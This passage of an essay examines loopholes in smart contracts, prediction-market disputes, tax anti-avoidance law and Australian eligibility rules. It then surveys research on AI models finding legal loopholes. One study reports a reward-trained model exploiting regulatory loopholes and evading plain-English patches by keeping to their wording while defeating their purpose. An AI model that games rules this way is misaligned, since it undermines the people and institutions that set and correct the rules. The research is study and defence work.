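The facts were clearer in a 2026 dispute about Strategy, a company that owns a large amount of bitcoin. Polymarket users had bet on whether it would sell any by 31 May. On 1 June, Strategy disclosed in an official filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. Bettors disagreed about whether a sale before the deadline counted if the company disclosed it the day after, rather than about the meaning of a word like "suit".

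The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that Polymarket could not override UMA's vote, but while the dispute was open it posted a bulletin telling voters, "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify." The voters settled the market as "No" on 3 June.

Requiring confirmation by the deadline is sensible because it lets a market pay out without waiting for later evidence. But the question was when Strategy would sell, and the filing appeared only one day after the deadline. If Polymarket wanted that requirement, it should have written it into the rules before people placed their bets.

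Two bettors, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in a New York court on 3 July. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) lists breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith among their claims. According to DL News, Polymarket's terms of use disclaim responsibility for the outcome of disputes. The court may therefore have to decide whether a company can let token holders settle a dispute, advise them on the answer and owe nothing if they get it wrong.

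Such disputes are becoming more common. Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes* reports that UMA's voters settled 230 contracts in April 2026, up from 79 six months earlier. In June they faced a market with $345 million at issue. Bettors disagreed about whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran met a requirement for a "permanent" end to hostilities (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

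### Would a data feed be better?

Some critics want to replace the voters with automatic data feeds. On Hyperliquid, a rival platform, the computers that run the blockchain settle each market from a data source chosen in advance. This prevents people from voting on markets they have bet on, but it works only if a feed contains the answer. For the Strategy market, a programmer would still have had to choose between the date of the sale and the date of the filing.

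Traders can also manipulate what a feed measures. Polymarket automatically settles its five-minute bets on the price of bitcoin. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes research on about 16,000 of these bets. The research found bursts of buying or selling on Binance just before settlement, followed by sharp price reversals. The feed reported a real price, as Mango's had when Eisenberg was pushing the price up.

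Liu and colleagues propose adding an appeal to the vote. Anyone who thought the voters were wrong could post a bond and send the case to a trusted reviewer, who could take the deposits of dishonest voters and compensate the people they had harmed. More than half of the disputes in their data arose because someone proposed an answer too early, so voters could handle most cases and the reviewer only a few. In a simulation based on past markets, 99% of the markets the system accepted needed no more than about $120 in rewards for voters under ordinary assumptions. This seems better than a vote with no appeal, but the reviewer is in effect a court of appeal, and the system still depends on the people who run it being trustworthy.

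### The European Union's stop switch

Article 36 of the EU Data Act already requires some smart contracts to have a stop switch. It covers people who sell smart contracts, or deploy them for others, to carry out data-sharing agreements. A carmaker might use such a contract to give repair shops access to vehicle data once they have paid. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal* lists the duties under Article 36, including a safe way to terminate or interrupt the contract, controls on access, an archive of its code and transactions, and consistency with the underlying agreement.

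Article 36 of the Data Act rules out a smart contract that nobody can stop, but only where the contract carries out a data-sharing agreement. It also makes the written agreement the standard for judging the code, whereas The DAO's terms gave priority to the code. An ordinary program for trading tokens doesn't carry out a data-sharing agreement, so blockchain companies' fear that the Act would make most smart contracts unlawful now looks exaggerated. CoinDesk's *EU's Data Act Final Draft Still Contains Controversial Smart Contract Kill Switch* (2023) reported that fear when legislators were finishing the Act.

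In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting these duties as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Frankfurt School's *Positions on individual provisions* (2026) supports the deletion on the grounds that the provision is impracticable. One difficulty is that the seller of a program may have no control over it once somebody else puts it on a public blockchain. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 changed the EU's AI Act but not the Data Act's rules on smart contracts. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes the Data Act changes as still under negotiation that month, so Article 36 remained law.

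### Keeping contracts narrow and unchangeable

Some developers reject all these devices and build contracts that nobody can alter, but that do very little. They argue that any key can be stolen. The thefts of 2026 support them, since compromised keys, staff accounts and signing systems led to far larger losses than flaws in smart contracts did. A government can also order a key holder to freeze somebody's money, but if a contract has no key, there is nobody to order. These developers deal with the risk of bad code by writing less of it, as in the contract that wraps ether, which is only a few dozen lines long.

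Liquity, which lends digital dollars to people who deposit ether, shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of this approach. Its developers kept no power to change the rules, so when they found a flaw in the second version soon after releasing it in early 2025, they couldn't repair the contract. They asked users to withdraw their money and released a corrected version a few months later. Nobody exploited the flaw first, but the plan depended on the developers finding it before a thief did and on users seeing the warning.

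Even Liquity needs an oracle to report the price of ether, which determines whether a loan is still safe. The wrapping contract doesn't need one because all the information it uses is already on the blockchain. A contract about suits, peace agreements or late deliveries depends on outside information, so its designers can only choose whom to trust to provide it and whether anyone can overrule that source.

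## Loopholes in written law and how courts close them

Written law has loopholes too, and far more people look for them. *Hacking the Tax Code*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier, compares a tax loophole to a software vulnerability and an avoidance strategy to an exploit. Thousands of tax lawyers and accountants examine every line of the tax code for loopholes. Some are deliberate, because lobbyists asked for them. An attacker on a blockchain can take money anonymously within minutes, but someone who finds and uses an accidental loophole in tax law has to file a return, and a court may decide years later that the transaction doesn't count.

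### A company that lasted six days

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of United Mortgage, which held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the proceeds. If United had handed them to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend of about $133,000. Instead, on 18 September, she set up a new company called Averill. Three days later United transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued its own shares to Gregory. On 24 September she dissolved Averill, took the Monitor shares and sold them. She reported a capital gain of about $76,000, which was smaller than the dividend would have been and was taxed at a lower rate.

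Her plan relied on a provision that let shareholders receive shares tax-free in a corporate reorganisation. Slightly simplified, the statute defined the term like this:

```
if a corporation transfers assets to a second corporation
and its owners control the second one immediately afterwards:
    the transfer is a reorganisation
```

Both conditions were true, so a program would have accepted the transaction. The Board of Tax Appeals accepted it too, reasoning that Congress had drafted the statute so carefully that judges should take it literally. Judge Learned Hand, on the federal appeals court, disagreed. He said that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, but "the meaning of a sentence may be more than that of the separate words". Congress had been thinking of companies that reorganise for business reasons, and Averill did no business.

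The Supreme Court agreed in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). It asked whether what Gregory had done, "apart from the tax motive, was the thing which the statute intended", and decided that it was not. She had to pay tax as if she had received a dividend.

Congress had meanwhile repealed the provision in 1934. The repeal closed Gregory's route, but it also taxed companies that split up for good commercial reasons, until Congress restored a version of the relief in 1951. The Court's decision, by contrast, did not affect genuine reorganisations, and later courts could apply its reasoning to schemes that nobody had thought of in 1935.

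### From a court decision to a statute

One such scheme reached the Supreme Court in *Knetsch v. United States* (1960). Karl Knetsch bought $4 million of savings bonds from an insurance company, almost entirely with money borrowed from the same company. The loan cost 3.5% a year and the bonds earned 2.5%, so the investment was certain to lose money. But Knetsch could deduct the interest from his taxable income. Over two years he paid the company $294,570, nearly all of it interest, and borrowed back $203,000. That left him

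$294,570 − $203,000 = $91,570

out of pocket, in return for a tax reduction of about $233,000. The Court disallowed the deduction because the deal gave him nothing of substance except the deduction.

American judges developed the economic substance doctrine from cases like these. Under the doctrine, a taxpayer gets no tax benefit from a transaction that changes nothing except the tax bill. Some courts upheld a transaction if it had either a real economic effect or a business purpose, while others required both. In 2010 Congress put the doctrine into the tax code and required both. The transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position "in a meaningful way", apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a "substantial purpose" other than reducing that tax.

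An expected pre-tax profit counts towards meeting this test only if it is substantial compared with the expected tax benefit. Knetsch would fail because he expected a loss before tax and a tax benefit of $233,000. A taxpayer whose transaction fails also owes a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if they did not disclose the relevant facts, and a lawyer's favourable opinion is no defence.

Other countries have a statutory general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities cancel a tax benefit even though the taxpayer complied with every specific rule. Canada's version applies if the taxpayer got a tax benefit, getting it was one of the main purposes of the transaction, and the transaction abused the provisions it relied on. To decide whether there was abuse, a judge has to work out what those provisions were for.

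### Why an anti-avoidance rule resists encoding

Despite its name, a general anti-avoidance rule is a standard. It lets thousands of tax rules stay precise, because courts can apply it to people who exploit the wording of those rules. Most taxpayers never encounter it, and their software can calculate what they owe from the precise rules alone.

A programmer could try to encode the American test by replacing "substantial" with a number, such as an expected profit of at least 10% of the tax benefit. An adviser with a scheme that saves $1 million in tax but earns no profit would then add a safe bond that earns $100,001, and the program would approve the package. A judge can see that the bond is unrelated to the scheme. The programmer can add a rule to exclude unrelated investments, but advisers would design schemes around that rule, as they would around any fixed definition of avoidance.

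Purpose is harder still to encode, because the program would need an entry for what each provision in the tax code is meant to achieve. Congress also did not define when its test applies. The 2010 statute requires courts to decide whether the doctrine is relevant as if Congress had never enacted the statute, so a programmer would have to work from 75 years of case law.

A smart contract could include a line prohibiting exploits, but someone would have to decide what counts as one. Projects that hold a pause key or rely on a jury have in effect assigned people to make that decision.

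### What taxpayers lose in certainty

A general standard makes it harder for people to know what they owe. If a court can cancel the result even when a company follows every specific rule, the company can't rely on the text, and an official who dislikes a transaction can use the standard's flexibility to challenge it. Schauer's argument about officials who misjudge the best outcome applies here too, to people who may owe millions.

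American law makes the problem worse than necessary. In 2010 the tax authority said it did not intend to issue general guidance on which kinds of transaction the doctrine covers, and it usually won't rule on the question for an individual taxpayer either. An honest business with an unusual transaction may therefore face an automatic penalty, with no way to ask beforehand whether the doctrine applies.

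Other systems limit the damage. The British rule, introduced in 2013, applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before using it. Canada's Supreme Court has given taxpayers the benefit of the doubt when it is unclear whether they abused a provision. With these safeguards, the uncertainty mainly affects people who deliberately operate close to the limits of the law. I doubt many of them planned their affairs around the law's purpose.

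Courts can't use this method in every area of law. Cancelling a tax advantage takes back money, but convicting people for defeating the spirit of a criminal statute would imprison them without fair warning. This is partly why Judge Clarke could accept that the Peraire-Buenos may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design and still acquit them.

### When purpose did not save the text

Section 44(i) of Australia's constitution bars anyone who is a "subject or a citizen" of a foreign power from parliament. It dates from 1901, and its broad aim is to keep out people with divided loyalties. In July 2017 Senator Scott Ludlam resigned after learning that he was still a citizen of New Zealand, which he had left at age three. Other members began to check their family histories. Barnaby Joyce, the deputy prime minister, was born in Australia, but his father came from New Zealand, and New Zealand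 law had made Joyce a citizen by descent without his knowledge.

The High Court heard the cases of seven politicians together in *Re Canavan* (2017). The government's lawyers argued that the section should disqualify only people who had chosen to acquire or keep a foreign citizenship, since nobody can feel loyalty to a country because of a citizenship they don't know they have. If a court can rely on a rule's purpose to excuse a passenger sleeping at a railway station, it might seem able to excuse Joyce in the same way.

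The court unanimously rejected the argument. The section's opening words already cover the act of acknowledging allegiance to a foreign power, while the words about citizens describe a status and don't require knowledge. A knowledge test would also force courts to investigate what each member knew and how sure they had been, leaving it unclear in the meantime who was validly in parliament. The judges thought that certainty about this was important in itself, and that candidates could find out the facts before they stood.

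The court disqualified five of the seven, including Joyce, whose government had a majority of one. It kept an exception to the literal words for people whose other country makes it impossible to give up its citizenship, because foreign law should not be able to exclude an Australian from parliament permanently. It also let Senator Nick Xenophon keep his seat, because his form of British nationality did not give him the right to live in Britain.

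The judges considered the rule's purpose and chose the strict reading because of it. Judges interpret a law to close a loophole or excuse a harmless breach only if they think that serves the law better. They may reasonably decide that a rule about who holds power should be predictable even when it produces a bad result.

Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, use the Australian crisis as their model of an undiscovered flaw in the law that causes serious disruption as soon as somebody notices it. In computer security, a "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's makers have had no time to fix. Sadler and Sherburn say the crisis disrupted government for about 18 months. It is an awkward example, because the High Court had already held in 1992 that dual citizens were ineligible unless they had taken reasonable steps to renounce their other citizenship, and the discoveries in 2017 were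 mostly about where politicians' parents had been born.

Simple software could have prevented much of the trouble. A form that asked candidates where their parents were born and flagged any birthplace outside Australia would have warned Joyce before he stood. Since 2019, candidates have had to complete a similar checklist.

### Planted flaws and rediscovered loopholes

Sadler and Sherburn wanted to know whether AI could find such flaws before people do. They asked lawyers to take real legislation and make a small, plausible change that broke it, for example by narrowing a definition so that a later prohibition no longer covered the conduct it targeted. Each puzzle took a lawyer three to ten hours to write. The models received both texts, but no internet access, and had to explain what had gone wrong.

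None of the six models did well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 10%, OpenAI's o3 scored 6.7%, and the weakest model scored 1.9%. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents*, summarises the version published in a journal in 2026, which still covers six models and has the same top score. The nine puzzles came from Australia, Britain, India and Brazil. All six models failed on four of them, and detection rates for the other five ranged from 3% to 30%.

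Each model tried every puzzle at least ten times, so the best score represents about nine successes in 90 attempts. Because there were only nine puzzles, its margin of error is 13.5 percentage points, larger than the score itself. All six models date from the first half of 2025. The results are a useful baseline for later models, but a poor guide to what models can do now.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had much more success with a different test in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They took 32 real sets of rules whose loopholes regulators had later closed, removed the amendments, and built a simulation of each. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-30B, by rewarding it for good results in the simulation, such as money saved, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model exploited one, the system added a patch in plain English that the model had to follow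 from then on.

One simulation rewarded travellers for reaching their destination cheaply. A flight to a city sometimes costs more than a longer journey that stops there, so a passenger can buy the longer ticket and leave at the stop. The trained model recommended doing this, carrying only hand luggage because checked bags go to the ticket's final destination, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings. One plan matched nine of the ten restrictions in the researchers' list of later amendments.

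Across the 32 simulations, the model's strategies matched 61% of the real amendments. The same model without the extra training matched 54% with the same number of attempts, so most of the ability existed before that training. Some of the matches may have come from memory, since these loopholes are publicly documented. But the trained model also found about 52% of the loopholes researchers planted in invented regulations, which it could not have read about.

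In five 100-round simulations, the model kept finding loopholes after the rules were patched, although the highest scores came early. Some later strategies used the old trick while following the new wording. Raising the penalties did more to delay the first discovery than to prevent later ones.

However, the simulation had no judge who, like Judge Hand, could reject a strategy that followed the words of a patch but defeated its purpose. It rejected only strategies that broke the words. It is therefore better evidence about smart contracts, or legal systems that rely only on amendments, than about tax law with an anti-avoidance rule. A good next experiment would add a judge who could apply such a rule and measure how many of the strategies survived.

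### A missing citation in German law

In *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, Ringe and Folkerts (2026) used language models to search for flaws in laws currently in force. They report finding a substantial number in German law that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded, and they published a few that they thought nobody could use to cause serious harm.

Their examples concern regulations, the detailed rules that a government makes under powers granted by parliament. Germany's constitution requires each regulation to cite the statutory provisions that authorise it, so that readers can check whether the government has exceeded its powers. Any part that those provisions do not cover is void.

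In July 2026 the government added a sentence to its regulation on occupational diseases that made the working papers of an expert advisory council confidential. The power to regulate the council's organisation is in subsection 1a of the relevant section of the Social Code, but the amendment cites only subsection 1, which deals with the diseases themselves. If Ringe and Folkerts are right, the confidentiality rule is void, and anyone who was refused the papers could challenge the refusal on that basis.

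The government could argue that citing subsection 1 was enough, because subsection 1a requires it to set out the council's organisation "in the regulation under subsection 1". A court might agree, but German courts take the citation requirement seriously. In 1999 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a regulation on battery hens partly because the government had not cited one of the regulation's legal bases. The government's purpose is clear in both cases, but that doesn't make up for the missing citation.

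This flaw resembles the slips in The DAO and Parity more than Gregory's scheme, since a few extra characters would have prevented it.

In *AIs Hacking the Law*, Schneier (2026) presents the German findings as a demonstration of something he predicted in his 2021 essay, *The Coming AI Hackers*. He writes that the practice is in its early stages but is "definitely something that's coming". I think the German case supports this claim, because it shows that models can find errors that officials missed. It does not yet show that people can profit from those errors on a large scale.

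### Can courts keep up?

Courts can close a loophole only if somebody brings it to them. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) distinguishes between tax strategies that are correct, meaning they would survive in court, and those that are merely viable, meaning there is a reasonable argument for them. Many strategies are viable but not correct, and the people who use them hope not to be audited.

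The penalties show how much depends on detection. Suppose a scheme without economic substance saves $1 million, and the taxpayer does not disclose it. If the authorities catch it, the taxpayer repays the $1 million and a 40% penalty. Ignoring interest and fees, and writing p for the chance of being caught, the expected gain is

$1,000,000 × (1 − p) − $400,000 × p,

which is positive whenever p is below about 71%. *Gregory* protects the treasury from such a taxpayer only if audits are likely or the taxpayer is cautious.

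Cheap AI searches for loopholes could give tax authorities many more schemes to audit. Blair-Stanek and colleagues report that o1-preview, a model from 2024, produced what appears to be a new tax strategy, although no model they tried could do this consistently. The models were also poor at recognising flawed schemes. When the researchers changed one step in each of 36 known schemes so that the scheme would fail, the three leading models still classified between 12 and 20 of them as viable. A taxpayer who relied on such a model would often end up with a bad scheme, which the tax authority would still have to find and challenge.

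*can we rely on law*, a post on LessWrong, gives more general reasons for worry. Standards work best when unusual behaviour is rare enough for judges to consider case by case. If thousands of people use different workarounds, each workaround deserves a hearing, and people can keep using them while they wait. Large parts of the law may also work only because hiring a lawyer to get around them costs too much. Nobody pays $1,000 an hour to avoid a $60 parking fine, but an AI model might do the work for a few cents.

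Amendments are also slow. The post describes how, in 2022, the United States limited how fast exported AI chips could exchange data, and the chipmaker Nvidia designed new versions that fell below the limit. The government tightened the rule in 2023, Nvidia produced another chip, and a licensing requirement followed in 2025. The simulations of Liu and colleagues showed the same pattern of workarounds and amendments, but each round of the chip controls took a year or more.

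Still, courts don't need to rule on every scheme separately. One decision can discourage everyone considering copying the scheme, and an authority can publish a list of arrangements it will challenge. The American tax authority keeps such a list, which supplied 29 of the 36 schemes in the test. Britain requires certain schemes to be disclosed, so officials hear about them early. A court or tax office can also use models to sort new schemes by how closely they resemble old ones, especially since models can take a stated purpose into account.

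Courts will therefore probably keep up with new loopholes through interpretation where large sums are at stake, the taxpayer is identifiable and the state can recover the money later. I am less confident about small claims, where a hearing costs more than the amount in dispute, and about irreversible actions.

### Drafting more like code

Scott Shapiro of Yale claims in *Posting Through the Singularity* (2026) that machines which take rules "more seriously than their authors" can find loopholes before lawyers do. He draws on software engineering and describes a lecture on model checkers by the computer scientist Ruzica Piskac, with whom he taught a class on security, law and logic. Like the solver that Heydari and Leowald proposed, model checkers look for violations of a stated requirement. The software that connects Windows to devices such as printers had often crashed the whole computer,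 and Microsoft used a model checker to find faults in it.

Somebody has to translate a statute into a formal language before a model checker can analyze it. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) tried this on part of the American tax code. When asked directly, GPT-4o detected a known inconsistency with only one of three prompting methods. Detection was reliable when the model helped translate the text into Prolog, the language of the British nationality program, and ordinary logical inference was used to find the inconsistency. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would probably need less help, but a lawyer can check each step of a proof in Prolog.

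Such a tool would suit the German error well, because it would only have to compare each provision with the powers the regulation cites. It could also have found Gregory's route, but only if someone had given it the right requirement, for example that no sequence of transfers should let an owner take out a company's assets without paying tax on a dividend. That requirement would also have flagged genuine reorganisations, so a person would have had to separate them from routes like Gregory's. The drafters of 1928 could have done that for the routes the tool found and left any it missed to a court.

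Turning every standard into a precise rule would be a mistake, because it would remove the protection that tax law gets from *Gregory*. Drafters can use these tools where courts are least likely to fix their mistakes, as with citations, deadlines and conditions of eligibility. Diakopoulos recommends that governments scan both existing law and new bills with language models. New bills are easier to fix, because a ministry can search a draft and correct it before anyone else has seen it. Anyone with a model can search the law already in force for loopholes, and each correction has to go through the legislature or ministry that made it.
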